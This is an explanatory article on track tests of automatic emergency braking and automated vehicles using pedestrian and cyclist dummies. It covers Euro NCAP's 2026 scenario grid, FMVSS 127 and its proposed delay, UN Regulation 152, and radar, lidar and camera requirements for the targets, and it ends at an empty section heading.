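# Testing Automated Vehicles with Pedestrian and Cyclist Dummies: Targets, Overlap Percentages and Constant-Speed Collision Geometry

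## What a dummy-target test is and what it is for

A dummy-target test is a closed-track trial in which a car drives towards a soft figure of a pedestrian or cyclist, on a course that ends in a collision unless the car acts to avoid it. Carmakers, test laboratories and regulators run these tests on cars that can brake or drive by themselves. Engineers group pedestrians and cyclists as vulnerable road users (VRUs) because they have no vehicle body around them.

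In one run, a car travels at 40 km/h along a straight, dry, otherwise empty track. An adult dummy stands off to the kerb side. At a time the laboratory has calculated in advance, the dummy starts across the track at 5 km/h, a walking pace. Two seconds before the planned impact, the car is 22.2 m short of the dummy's path and the dummy has 2.8 m left to walk. Nobody touches the brake, so unless the car brakes by itself, its front hits the dummy. The run ends when the car stops, when it hits the dummy, or when the dummy has walked clear of the car's path, which can happen if the car slows without stopping.

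The speeds and finishing conditions come from the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the current rulebook of Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for buyers. The scenario's full name is Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Adult. Nearside means the kerb side of the car, which is the right in countries that drive on the right, and farside means the side towards oncoming traffic. The protocol uses these terms so that the same rules apply to left-hand-drive and right-hand-drive cars. In the run above, the laboratory aims for the centre of the car's front. It can also aim for points to either side, given as percentages of the car's width.

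Such tests are meant to prevent deaths that number in the thousands each year. In the United States, drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024, or 18% of all traffic deaths, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026) reports 1,103 cyclist deaths that year, or 2.8%. In the European Union, 19,350 people died on the roads in 2025, according to the final count in the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). An earlier Commission release, *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*, gives the shares as 18% pedestrians and 9% cyclists, which implies around 3,500 pedestrian and 1,750 cyclist deaths a year.

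The American figures also support using a frontal test. NHTSA counted 1,035 cyclists who died in 2024 after a collision with a single vehicle, and 869 of them collided with its front. The daylight test is less representative of fatal pedestrian collisions, since 76% of the pedestrian deaths in NHTSA's figures happened in the dark. Euro NCAP has laboratories run the crossing test both by day and at night.

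### The equipment on the track

Engineers call the car the vehicle under test (VUT) and the dummy the target. The VUT is an ordinary new car carrying a test driver, measuring instruments and ballast, which together weigh 200 kg. The target stands on a carrier platform, a low plate that is pulled across the track by a belt or moves under its own power. Euro NCAP ignores the platform when determining the moment of impact, which is when the measured outline of the car reaches a virtual rectangle around the dummy.

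Robots work the controls because a human driver would struggle to hold the same speed and line closely enough to repeat a near-collision. A steering robot turns the wheel and must keep the car within 5 cm of its intended path. An accelerator robot can hold the speed, which must stay between 40 and 41 km/h in the run above. The dummy's speed may vary by only 0.2 km/h either way.

In some cars, a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator overrides the automatic braking. A robot holding the car at its test speed would do the same, so it has to release the pedal once the car has lost 5 km/h. In some collision-warning tests with car and motorcycle targets, a braking robot stands in for the driver and presses the brake 1.2 seconds after the alarm, which is Euro NCAP's allowance for human reaction time.

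Laboratories use differential GPS to coordinate the car and the target. It corrects the satellite signal with readings from a fixed station whose position is known, and it supplies a common clock for the data from both. Euro NCAP requires at least 100 samples a second, with position accurate to 3 cm and speed to 0.1 km/h. The common clock matters because if the car arrives a tenth of a second late, the dummy has moved 14 cm further across the car's front, and the collision differs slightly from the one the laboratory planned.

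Engineers most often use these data to find the time to collision (TTC), the time left before the car strikes the target if both keep their present speed. With the car 22.2 m away and moving at 11.1 m/s, the TTC is 2 seconds. The forecast changes whenever the car changes speed. A car that has braked to 20 km/h with 10 m still to go has a TTC of 1.8 seconds, even if it will stop well short of the dummy.

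### Emergency braking and automated driving

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is braking that the car starts by itself when it detects a likely collision. The driver still controls everything else, and AEB is needed only if the driver has failed to react, so it can act very late. A car that brakes at 9 m/s², close to what a good dry surface allows, stops from 40 km/h in 6.9 m. If we ignore the time the brakes take to build up pressure, the car can start braking as late as a TTC of about 0.6 seconds. The dummy is then about 0.9 m from the meeting point. If that point is the centre of a car 1.8 m wide, the dummy is only just entering the car's path.

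An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, so it is also responsible for the seconds before emergency braking is needed. If it brakes gently from 40 km/h, at 2 m/s², as a considerate driver might when approaching a red light, it needs 30.9 m to stop and has to start braking at a TTC of about 2.8 seconds. At that moment, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is 3.9 m from the meeting point, about 3 m outside the car's path, and may well still be on the pavement. To stop gently, the system has to forecast that the pedestrian will step out, or else slow down because they might.

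Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022) argue in *Testing predictive automated driving systems* that track tests mainly measure last-second reactions, because the procedure does not let the car change its speed or path until the last moment, even when its software has interpreted the situation correctly long before. They had an interest in making this argument, since they had built a predictive system and tested it with dummies, but their objection follows from the design of the standard run. The laboratory keeps the car at its test speed until one of the car's safety systems intervenes, because the planned collision depends on a fixed approach.

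Testers use the same kind of test for an ADS as for AEB partly because the targets, platforms and rules already exist. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues concentrated on track tests partly because these are the more mature method. The better reason is that an ADS sometimes gets no more warning than AEB does. When a pedestrian comes out from behind a parked car, both have to stop within the same few metres. In Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues' trials, the prediction software did not help in that situation, though it did when the pedestrian was in plain view.

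A dummy-target test gives stronger evidence when a car fails than when it passes. An automated car that hits the dummy in a standard run has failed at something many ordinary family cars can do. A car that stops in time has demonstrated its emergency braking, but the test doesn't show how it drives in the ten seconds before an emergency.

### Who runs these tests

Consumer rating bodies are the most visible users of these tests. Under the Euro NCAP scheme, the manufacturer first predicts how its car will perform at every combination of speed and meeting point, and the laboratory then checks a random sample of those predictions on the track. A poor rating does not by itself keep a car off the market.

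Legal approval takes two broad forms. Europe uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before the maker may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker itself declares that its cars meet the standards. A track test suits either system because a second laboratory can repeat the test and compare the results.

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues describe a proposal by a working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe to combine three kinds of evidence about automated vehicles. An audit, which includes simulation, covers the widest range of situations. Track tests with pedestrian, cyclist and car targets cover the dangerous ones. Finally, the vehicle takes something like a driving test in real traffic.

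Developers also run dummy-target tests, presumably more than anyone else, because a team that has changed its braking software wants to know the same day whether the car still stops. Euro NCAP accepts a manufacturer's own track data or a simulation in place of a laboratory run when the run would be too fast for the target platforms or too risky for people and equipment.

### What the track offers beside simulation and public roads

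The main advantage of testing on a track is that the tyres, the road surface and the object that the camera and radar detect are all physical. The laboratory can also stage a near-collision on demand and repeat it. Doing this on a public road would endanger people, and waiting for a near-collision to happen there by chance would take a very long time.

Simulation is far cheaper per run than a track test, and it can cover cases that would destroy any platform. For an adult walking out from the nearside by day, for example, Euro NCAP's grid has 30 combinations of six car speeds and five meeting points. The laboratory normally drives five of them. A simulation can run all 30 and then vary the dummy's speed and heading in each.

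Simulation results are only as good as the models of the sensors, the brakes and the pedestrian. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues rate simulation low on fidelity for this reason, and they regard track tests as essential for measuring the gap between the simulated car and the real one. In an intermediate method, a real car runs on rollers while a computer simulates its surroundings.

Unlike the other two, public roads have people who behave as they please and react to the car. They also have bad weather, whereas Euro NCAP runs its track tests without rain, in wind below 10 m/s and at temperatures between 5 and 40°C. Evidence that the system still works in fog, with dirt on the sensors or facing a low sun has to come from the manufacturer's records of real driving.

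A staged collision also cannot reveal false alarms, because braking is always the right response. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test at 40 km/h or above, Euro NCAP requires the manufacturer to show in a dossier that the system seldom brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. But nobody controls what happens on the open road. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues think open-road driving covers only typical situations. They assign critical situations to the track and simulation, and rare and complicated ones to simulation alone. This division is their judgement, not a measurement, but it fits how Euro NCAP's rating scheme now splits the work.

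If every laboratory repeats the same scene with the same dummy, a manufacturer can tune its software to that scene, and the score is then a poor guide to how the vehicle performs on real streets. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues call this overfitting and consider track tests much more prone to it than open-road driving.

The 2026 rules partly address the complaint. Euro NCAP draws the runs at random and can add small disturbances, such as a pedestrian dummy that moves up to 3 km/h faster than the standard one, so tuning for a single run is unlikely to work well. But the manufacturer still knows the whole grid in advance and can get the same model of dummy for its own track.

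## Choosing the test scenarios

The test grid, which carmakers can study in advance, is based on crash records. Researchers grouped similar collisions, described a typical case from each group in numbers, and turned those numbers into instructions that a track crew can repeat. Their choice of what to leave out depended almost as much on what cars could do at the time as on the crashes.

### From crash records to test scenes

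Police files cover most injury crashes in a country but give little detail about each one. In-depth studies, in which investigators take measurements at the crash site, give far more detail but cover far fewer crashes. *The Development of a Consumer Test Procedure for Pedestrian Sensitive AEB* (Grover, Avery and Knight, 2015) describes how British researchers used both sources. The work came from the AEB Group, a partnership of insurers' research centres, carmakers and parts suppliers, and Euro NCAP adopted the result for its 2016 ratings.

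The researchers used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups cases sharing many features. The largest cluster in both sets of British records consisted of pedestrians crossing from the nearside, in daylight and fine weather, in front of cars averaging 43 km/h. Fewer than half of the drivers braked, and the average loss of speed was only 7 km/h, so automatic braking could have reduced speeds much more. The next cluster, with 14% of the cases, consisted of children who ran out from the nearside from behind a vehicle or other obstruction. Another 21% were people who crossed in the dark, sometimes in the wet, in front of cars averaging 50 km/h. These night-time cases accounted for 42% of the deaths.

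The group then compared the British figures with data from partners abroad. In Europe, about three-quarters of frontal collisions with pedestrians fitted one of three scenarios: an adult walking from the nearside in open view, someone walking out from behind an obstruction, or an adult running from the farside. Hidden pedestrians were a bigger problem in Britain, and pedestrians from the farside in Germany. Nearly all the cars had been travelling at less than 60 km/h, which is still the top speed in Euro NCAP's crossing tests.

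Other projects worked on the same problem in parallel. The vFSS group (advanced Forward-looking Safety Systems) used records from German insurers, the inspection company DEKRA and GIDAS, the German In-Depth Accident Study. It wanted a procedure that would treat every type of sensor alike. AsPeCSS, an EU-funded project, also settled on three base scenes. An interim paper, *European project AsPeCSS*, calculated how much each type of crash should count across the 27 EU countries. It averaged and extrapolated the available data, so the weights are estimates for countries without detailed records. It also assumed that carmakers would put avoiding false alarms above almost everything else, which implies that a car will brake late. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the project contributed to Euro NCAP's working groups.

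Test scenarios for cyclists came later. The CATS consortium, led by the Dutch research institute TNO, analysed collisions between cars and cyclists and prepared the tests that Euro NCAP introduced in 2018. PROSPECT, an EU project on both pedestrians and cyclists, searched a wider set of records, including the EU's CARE crash database, national statistics from Germany, Sweden and Hungary, and Volvo's files on cyclist crashes.

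Crossing is still the most common scenario in newer data. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, analysed German and Swedish crashes for a research project that included Toyota, Volvo and two insurers. In 52 to 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes, depending on the dataset and its weighting, the pedestrian was crossing the path of a car driving straight ahead. These crashes caused 63 to 82% of the deaths. The car was turning in 12 to 16% of crashes, and in another 2 to 8% the car and the pedestrian were both moving along the road. Many of the remaining cars were reversing, which a frontal test cannot cover.

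### Settling the speeds and the difficulty

Crash records seldom contain the pedestrian's speed. The British investigators could tell that many adults coming from the farside had been running, but not how fast, so the AEB Group assumed 8 km/h. There was general agreement on 5 km/h for walking. AsPeCSS data suggested that many people crossing from the farside were elderly and moved at about 3 km/h. Grover and colleagues reasoned that a car either detects such a slow walker or doesn't, and that a slow walker, once detected, is easier to avoid than a faster pedestrian. The slow-pedestrian test therefore became an entry condition, which a car had to meet in a single run.

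Later reconstructions support the test speeds as averages. In 471 German crossing crashes, Petersson and colleagues found that two seconds before the collision, cars averaged 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left. The pedestrians averaged about 7 km/h, which is between the two dummy speeds, but the standard deviation was more than 4 km/h, so many were much slower or faster than either dummy.

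Track trials also changed the list of scenarios. The AEB Group first had the child run out at 8 km/h towards a point a quarter of the way across the car's front. The best car slowed by about 5 km/h from a test speed of 20 to 25 km/h, and simulations suggested that future systems would do only a little better. Grover and colleagues then lowered the child's speed and moved the impact point to the centre of the car's front.

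A slower child and a more central impact point give the car more time to stop. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide brakes at 9 m/s² and reacts only when the child enters its path. At 8 km/h, a child heading for the quarter point covers the last 0.45 m in 0.2 seconds, so the car can stop from about 13 km/h. At 5 km/h, the speed Euro NCAP now uses, a child heading for the centre takes 0.65 seconds, so the car can stop from about 42 km/h.

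The group spread the difficult features across the three scenes. The adult walking from the nearside was hit near the edges of the car's front, because 42% of the British collisions were in the nearside quarter and 22% in the farside quarter. The adult from the farside ran, and the child came out from behind parked cars but was hit by the centre of the car's front.

The 2016 tests did not include darkness, although many of the deaths happen in the dark. Street lighting varies from region to region, a laboratory would have to control it closely, and nobody knew whether the dummy looked enough like a person at night. Grover and colleagues expected these problems to delay the procedure, so they instead proposed extra points for carmakers who confirmed that their systems worked in low light.

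The list was therefore a compromise between how people die and what a car of 2015 could do. This is reasonable for a consumer rating, because a test that every car fails doesn't help buyers choose between cars. In the final trials, a Mini with a single camera mostly slowed down before the impact, while a Lexus with radar, a stereo camera and infrared avoided the collision in almost every test except the one with the hidden child. The compromise also makes the score a poor estimate of how many real collisions a car would avoid.

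### The Euro NCAP grid of 2026

Euro NCAP now sorts its pedestrian and cyclist tests into crossing, longitudinal and turning scenes. In a longitudinal scene, the person moves ahead of the car in the same direction. In a turning scene, the car turns at a junction and the person crosses the road it is entering. Each scene's code begins with CP for car-to-pedestrian or CB for car-to-bicyclist, followed by letters such as N for nearside, F for farside, A for adult and O for obstructed.

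| Code | What the target does | Target speed (km/h) | Car speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPNA | Adult walks from the nearside | 5 | 10–60 | Day and night |
| CPFA | Adult runs from the farside | 8 | 10–60 | Day and night |
| CPNCO | Child comes from behind parked cars, nearside | 5 | 10–60 | Day and night |
| CBNA | Cyclist comes from the nearside | 15 | 10–60 | Day |
| CBNAO | Cyclist comes from behind parked cars, nearside | 10 | 10–60 | Day |
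| CBFA | Cyclist comes from the farside | 20 | 10–60 | Day |
| CPLA | Adult walks ahead of the car | 5 | 10–80 | Day and night |
| CBLA | Cyclist rides ahead of the car | 15 or 20 | 20–80 | Day |
| CPTA | Adult crosses as the car turns | 5 | 10–25 | Day |
| CBTA | Cyclist crosses as the car turns | 15 | 10–25 | Day |

These scenes carry 20 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. Crossing scenes are worth 10, longitudinal scenes 5 and turning scenes 5, each split equally between pedestrians and cyclists. In the longitudinal scenes, a car can also earn points between 50 and 80 km/h by warning the driver in time. In the turning scenes, the car turns across the oncoming lane at 10 to 25 km/h, or towards the kerb side at 10 km/h.

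Tests at the lowest car speeds are harder than they look because the dummy approaches at a wide angle. If the car and dummy hold constant speeds and are due to collide at the centre of the car's front, the dummy stays at the same angle from straight ahead, measured from that centre. The tangent of this angle is the dummy's speed divided by the car's. The angle is 7 degrees for a walking adult and a car at 40 km/h, but 63 degrees for a cyclist at 20 km/h and a car at 10 km/h, so a sensor that only faces forward never detects the approaching cyclist. For the same reason, none of the cars in the AEB Group's early trials with the nearside adult responded at 10 km/h.

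Euro NCAP's pedestrian points only loosely match how often each kind of crash happens. Among pedestrian crashes of the three kinds that Euro NCAP tests, crossing accounts for about 73% in both the weighted German data and the Swedish insurance data of Petersson and colleagues. Longitudinal crashes account for 4% in the German data and 11% in the Swedish data. Euro NCAP gives crossing half of the pedestrian points and longitudinal scenes a quarter. A rating body may have good reasons to reward progress on a rarer crash, but a buyer shouldn't read the total as a forecast of how many collisions the car would prevent.

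The weight given to hidden targets is closer to the crash records. The hidden child and hidden cyclist scenes account for half of the crossing points, and 41% of the German crossing crashes with pedestrians involved an obstruction. But in 16% of those crashes the hidden pedestrian came from the left, which is the farside in Germany, and no pedestrian scene in the grid covers this. Petersson and colleagues also note that the tests omit pedestrians who appear between vehicles. There is no night test for cyclists.

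### What the standard and extended ranges are for

For each scene, Euro NCAP sets out a table of car speeds and meeting points and divides the cells into a standard range and an extended range. The standard range covers the scene in its simplest, most controlled form and represents the baseline performance that Euro NCAP expects. The extended range adds a little complexity by changing only the meeting point and the speeds of the car and the target, so a carmaker can't fail an extended test because of a strange background or an unusual dummy.

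In the turning tests, for example, laboratories drive the extended-range 25 km/h turn along the same curve as the 20 km/h turn. Everything else in the scene stays the same, but the car has less time.

An extended test can therefore show whether a car's braking still works close to the conditions its engineers probably tuned it for. However, the extended range accounts for only 2 of the rating's 20 points for pedestrians and cyclists. The standard range accounts for 16, and the remaining 2 are for robustness layers, which are disturbances such as a faster pedestrian.

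### The American and United Nations lists

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, has a shorter list. The online edition of the federal regulations, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, contains five pedestrian scenes:

- An adult crosses from the right at 5 km/h, with the car at 10 to 60 km/h.
- An adult crosses from the left at 8 km/h, with the car at 10 to 60 km/h.
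- A child crosses from the right at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars, with the car at 10 to 50 km/h.
- An adult stands still in the car's path, facing away, with the car at 10 to 55 km/h.
- An adult walks ahead of the car at 5 km/h, with the car at 10 to 65 km/h.

FMVSS 127 uses the same dummy speeds as Euro NCAP, but it has no turning or cyclist scenarios. Its night tests cover the adult from the right, the standing adult and the adult walking ahead, and testers run them once with low beams and once with high beams. It tests the runner from the left and the hidden child only by day, whereas Euro NCAP also tests them at night. Euro NCAP's frontal protocol has no standing pedestrian.

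The American standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter about speed than Euro NCAP. Euro NCAP tests in steps of 10 km/h, or 5 km/h in turns. Under FMVSS 127, the government may test at any speed within the range, so a car that avoids the dummy at 40 and 50 km/h but hits it at 47 km/h does not comply. The car must also avoid the dummy completely, whereas a rating program can give partial points.

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries use to approve new models, is shorter still. In its pedestrian test, a child dummy crosses in plain view at 5 km/h, with the car at selected speeds between 20 and 60 km/h. A later amendment added a bicycle that crosses at 15 km/h. In both tests, the meeting point is the centre of the car. The regulation has no tests with a hidden child, a person moving along the road or a turning car, and none at night. A car can therefore be approved in Europe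 without a track test of whether it brakes for pedestrians in the dark, although a carmaker that wants a good Euro NCAP rating has to do much more.

### Where FMVSS 127 stands

As of early December 2026, carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, and small manufacturers have a year longer. The government has proposed delaying both dates by two years but has not yet finalized the change.

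Congress ordered a rule of this kind in the infrastructure law of November 2021. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, trace what happened after NHTSA issued it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider. That November, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian scenario and clarified the warning signals but denied the other requests. The association's president predicted that the rule would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without really improving safety.

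On 17 January 2025, the association asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to review recent rules and consider postponing them. In late February, the court put the case on hold at the government's request, and according to Harris and colleagues it was still on hold in April 2026. The Department of Transportation had told the court on 23 March that it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years.

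On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031 for most carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. The agency announced the notice under the title *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the dates will not change until it issues a final rule. The public has 60 days from the notice's publication in the Federal Register to comment.

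NHTSA bases the delay on preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on unnecessary braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the move an "unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds it odd that the same department is hurrying automated vehicles onto the road, since they also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because an automated vehicle often carries many more sensors than a family car. But if NHTSA's own estimate is right, the delay will lead to more deaths and injuries. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year once compliant cars had replaced older ones.

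### A short list or a wide grid

A short list of test scenarios is cheaper, and everyone can understand it. The AEB Group kept its list short to limit costs, even though the crash data would have justified many more scenarios. A government agency also needs a test it can defend in court, because a failure may force a carmaker to recall its cars. With five scenarios, the agency can describe each one exactly.

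A short list also leaves the laboratory time to repeat tests. If a car has a 10% chance of hitting the dummy in each run of a scene, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the problem. Euro NCAP's crossing tables alone contain 246 combinations of scene, car speed, meeting point and lighting, so a laboratory that tested even a modest share of them would have little time left for repeats.

A wide grid of test scenarios is useful because a car may fail every time in an untested scenario, and no number of repeats of the others would reveal it. Hamdane, Serre and colleagues (2014), in *Description of pedestrian crashes in accordance with characteristics of Active Safety Systems*, called the test protocols of their time incomplete because they covered few scenarios, while real crashes vary in speed, path, weather and road layout.

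Petersson and colleagues want more realistic test scenes with posts, parked vehicles and other people, but they accept that staging all of them would take far more work. Simulation can't yet cover these scenes because good enough sensor models are still in development. Euro NCAP reduces the testing needed by checking a random sample of manufacturers' predicted results, but this works only if the sample is large enough to make a false prediction risky.

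For a legal minimum, the American approach of testing a few scenes at any speed within a range seems the better choice, because it leaves carmakers little room to tune their cars to the test and the government can still enforce it. A rating body can take more risks with its scenes, because a badly designed test only lowers a car's score and doesn't stop its sale. Euro NCAP, for example, has had cyclist tests since 2018, while FMVSS 127 still has none.

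## Choosing and checking the dummy

Every pedestrian and cyclist scene in Euro NCAP's grid uses one of three dummies: an adult, a child or an adult on a bicycle. A car brakes for the dummy only if its software recognises a light foam body on a moving plate as a person. The laboratory therefore has to rule out the dummy as the cause of a failed test. This is difficult because cars carry different sensors, and a dummy that a camera detects easily may reflect almost no radar signal.

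### What each sensor picks up

The basic requirements go back to *Evaluation of Pedestrian Targets for Use in Automomous Emergengy Brake System Testing*, by Lemmen, Stoll and colleagues. They reported for a working group that combined the work of the AEB Group, vFSS and AsPeCSS before Euro NCAP introduced its pedestrian tests.

Camera systems detect pedestrians with software trained on images of real people. The dummy therefore needs human proportions, a walking posture with the legs apart, and clothes that stand out from the road. Its height matters too, because a single camera has to estimate distance from apparent size. If the software assumes that an adult is 1.80 m tall, a height error of 2 cm, which the vFSS specification allows, shifts the estimated distance by about 25 cm when the dummy is 22 m away.

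A lidar times the return of near-infrared laser pulses, so it depends on how strongly a surface reflects them. Lemmen and colleagues specified that clothes and skin should reflect 40 to 60% of near-infrared light, and hair 20 to 50%. Visible colour is a poor guide to infrared reflectance. For example, the standard dummies now wear a black shirt that must still reflect about half of the infrared light that reaches it. Reflective tape does not fix a dummy that reflects too little infrared light, because a strong reflection at short range can overload the receiver.

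Engineers describe how strongly a target reflects radar by its radar cross section, the area of an idealised reflector that would return an equally strong echo. They usually give it in dBsm, decibels relative to one square metre, so 0 dBsm is 1 m² and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A small metal corner reflector could match a person's total echo, but the echo would all come from one point. A dummy has to reflect from its whole body, partly because a radar beam covers only part of a person at close range. If all its foil is on the chest, its echo may vanish as the car gets near.

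Radar also measures speed from the Doppler shift of the returning wave. When a person walks, the planted foot stands still while the other swings forward faster than the body, so the echo contains a spread of speeds, which engineers call the micro-Doppler signature.

Bicycle wheels produce a more regular radar signature. The bottom of a rolling wheel is momentarily at rest where it touches the road, and the top moves at twice the speed of the bicycle. Suppose a car at 40 km/h and a cyclist at 15 km/h are on a collision course. The radar measures only the part of each speed along the line between them. The frame closes on the car at 43 km/h, but the echoes from the wheels range from 37 to 48 km/h. On a plot of speed against distance, the wheels appear as two lines joined by the frame, forming an H. A dummy on a bicycle with locked wheels would lack this pattern.

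### Dummies measured against living people

When the working group began, published values for a person's radar cross section ranged from −8 to +4.8 dBsm, nearly a twentyfold difference. In August 2012 the EU project MOSARIM therefore measured people and dummies with the same equipment, at the European Microwave Signature Laboratory in Ispra, Italy. Each stood on a turntable 3.4 m from the antennas, which operated in the two car radar bands, around 24 GHz and 77 GHz. The researchers turned the dummies in steps of one degree and the two volunteers in steps of five. The volunteers wore cotton clothes, then a thin plastic-coated raincoat and then a thicker one.

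Averaged over all angles and outfits, the volunteers' radar cross-section was −4.5 dBsm (about 0.35 m²) in the lower band and −5.5 dBsm (about 0.28 m²) in the upper. The raincoats made a clear difference in the upper band. One volunteer's cross-section rose from −6.1 dBsm in cotton to −3.5 dBsm in the thick coat, making the echo 1.8 times as strong. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a radar could detect the same person from about 16% further away in the coat. The echo also varied by roughly 10 dB as a volunteer turned.

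Lemmen and colleagues then compared two foam dummies with a volunteer. The first had small pieces of aluminium tape on its body. Its echo varied strongly from one angle to the next, and part of it seemed to come from components inside the dummy. The second wore a suit of fabric and aluminium that made its whole surface reflective, and its profile closely resembled the volunteer's. They recommended reflection spread over the whole body, with the volunteers' averages as the target values. The recommendation about the suit is well founded because it is consistent with the physics. The target values are less well supported because they come from two adults and no children.

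The evidence for cameras came from a workshop in July 2012 at BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute. The workshop tested seven adult and five child dummies, all in the same jeans and shirt, with 16 vehicles that had different sensors. Test engineers watched the sensor readings and marked each dummy from 1 (comparable to a human) to 4 (not comparable). Dummies that were closer to the draft specification scored better, and posture particularly affected the scores. The marks were subjective and the organisers had not controlled the background well, so the ranking is only rough, but it largely matched the confidence values logged by the sensors.

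The CATS consortium made a similar comparison for the cyclist. In *Bicyclist Target Specification*, Fritz, Wimmer and van Montfort (2016) describe how a car with a 77 GHz Bosch radar drove slowly towards a standing target, from 40 m to 4 m. They averaged five approaches and plotted the dummy's echo against a real cyclist's at five viewing angles. Two of the three researchers worked for 4a, the company whose dummy they were measuring. They warned that another radar, or the same one mounted elsewhere, may give slightly different values.

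### Why the target has to survive a hit

A car that fails a run hits the dummy, and the impact must not spoil the next run. If it shifted a camera or radar on its mounting, later runs would test a damaged car. A camera turned by one degree places a pedestrian 22 m ahead almost 40 cm too far to the side. The test driver also has to be safe, and a laboratory can't afford to lose a dummy with every failure.

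Some early test rigs hung the dummy from an overhead frame, called a portal, and pulled it away just before contact, so engineers had to extrapolate the car's speed at the moment it would have hit the dummy. Portals also worked only for crossing scenes. Current tests let the car hit the target.

A target that is safe to hit has to be very different from a person on the inside. Lemmen and colleagues suggested that no part should weigh more than 5 kg and that soft foam should cover every part. But foam reflects little radar, so the metal that makes the target visible to radar has to go into a thin outer layer. A bicycle is even harder to imitate, because much of a real one is bare metal tube. Fritz and colleagues asked for frame tubes 25 to 35 mm thick with a black metallic surface, but limited the bicycle and rider together to 11 kg.

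### From the ACEA specification to the ISO standards

Lemmen and colleagues expected the first Euro NCAP tests to use dummies with rigid legs, because repeatable leg movement was technically hard. The car industry solved the problem sooner than they expected, when ACEA, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, helped to develop a dummy with two moving legs. It was already on sale in March 2016 (Automotive Testing Technology International, 2016). The developers published its specification so that anyone could build a similar dummy, according to *Auto industry develops articulated pedestrian dummy*, a release from the parts suppliers' association CLEPA. Carmakers thus helped to design a dummy used to rate their own cars, but rivals and laboratories can check the published specification, which limits the harm this could do.

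CATS based its cyclist dummy on the ACEA adult, using the same body size, black shirt and blue jeans, and list of sensors the dummy had to work with. The ACEA document is still in use, and the dummy maker Humanetics (2025) lists compliance with version 2.0 in its data sheet. However, Euro NCAP now defines its targets by international standards.

ISO 19206-2 (ISO, 2018) sets the requirements for pedestrian targets. It covers two figures, an average-sized man in a walking posture and a child of six or seven in a running posture. The adult leans about 5 degrees from upright and the child about 12. The legs may be rigid or articulated, though Euro NCAP accepts only articulated ones. Arm movement is optional, since real pedestrians don't always swing their arms.

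The main physical and sensor requirements are:

- **Clothing:** a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers in different, non-reflective colours, preferably black and blue. They should fit loosely without fluttering.
- **Radar:** the maker measures real people, sets limits from the results and checks that the dummy falls within them. Moving legs must produce a micro-Doppler spread comparable to a person's.
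- **Impact:** a hit at 60 km/h should cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car, and the crew should be able to repair the dummy on site with hand tools.
- **Temperature:** the dummy must meet all requirements between −5 and 40°C.
- **Platform:** it should blend in with the road surface, and the dummy's shoes should be at most 25 mm above the road. The legs must not move while the dummy stands still.

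Some of these specifications are not mandatory. ISO uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, and it says a dummy's radar echo "should" be comparable to a real pedestrian's. A body temperature like a person's, which matters for thermal cameras, is optional, and the dummies in common use when ISO published the standard did not have one. 4activeSystems' *4activePA* (2024) lists a heated pedestrian as an extra. A dummy also has to meet only the requirements for the sensors it is meant for, so a buyer has to check which sensors its certificate covers.

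ISO (2020) published the first edition of the cyclist standard, 19206-4, in November 2020. The draft issued for comment (ISO, 2019) covers adult and child riders and specifies two torso angles, 10 degrees for an upright rider and 30 degrees for a sportier one. The wheels must turn at a rate that matches the bicycle's speed, or the maker must produce the same effect by other means. Pedalling legs are optional, as they were for CATS, because cyclists often coast.

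According to Fritz and colleagues, each wheel of the cyclist dummy should have a radar cross-section of about 1 to 10 dBsm when seen from the side, the frame 1 to 16 dBsm and the rider −5 to 5 dBsm. The bicycle can therefore return far more radar energy than the rider. The ranges are also wide enough that two compliant dummies can give a radar quite different amounts of warning. A wheel at the upper limit returns eight times the echo of one at the lower limit, so a radar would get an equally strong echo from it about 1.7 times further away.

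Neither standard has a newer edition. ISO reviewed and confirmed the pedestrian standard in 2024, then registered a revision project that October, which has not yet produced a new text. In Britain, BSI's *Road vehicles. Test devices for target vehicles, vulnerable road users* is listed as "Current, Under Review". The Swedish version of the cyclist standard, SIS's *SS-ISO 19206-4* (2020), is still the first edition. Dummies in 2026 are therefore built to requirements that experts wrote for the sensors of 2018 and 2020, when car radars and cameras were considerably cruder.

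### The three targets and their platforms

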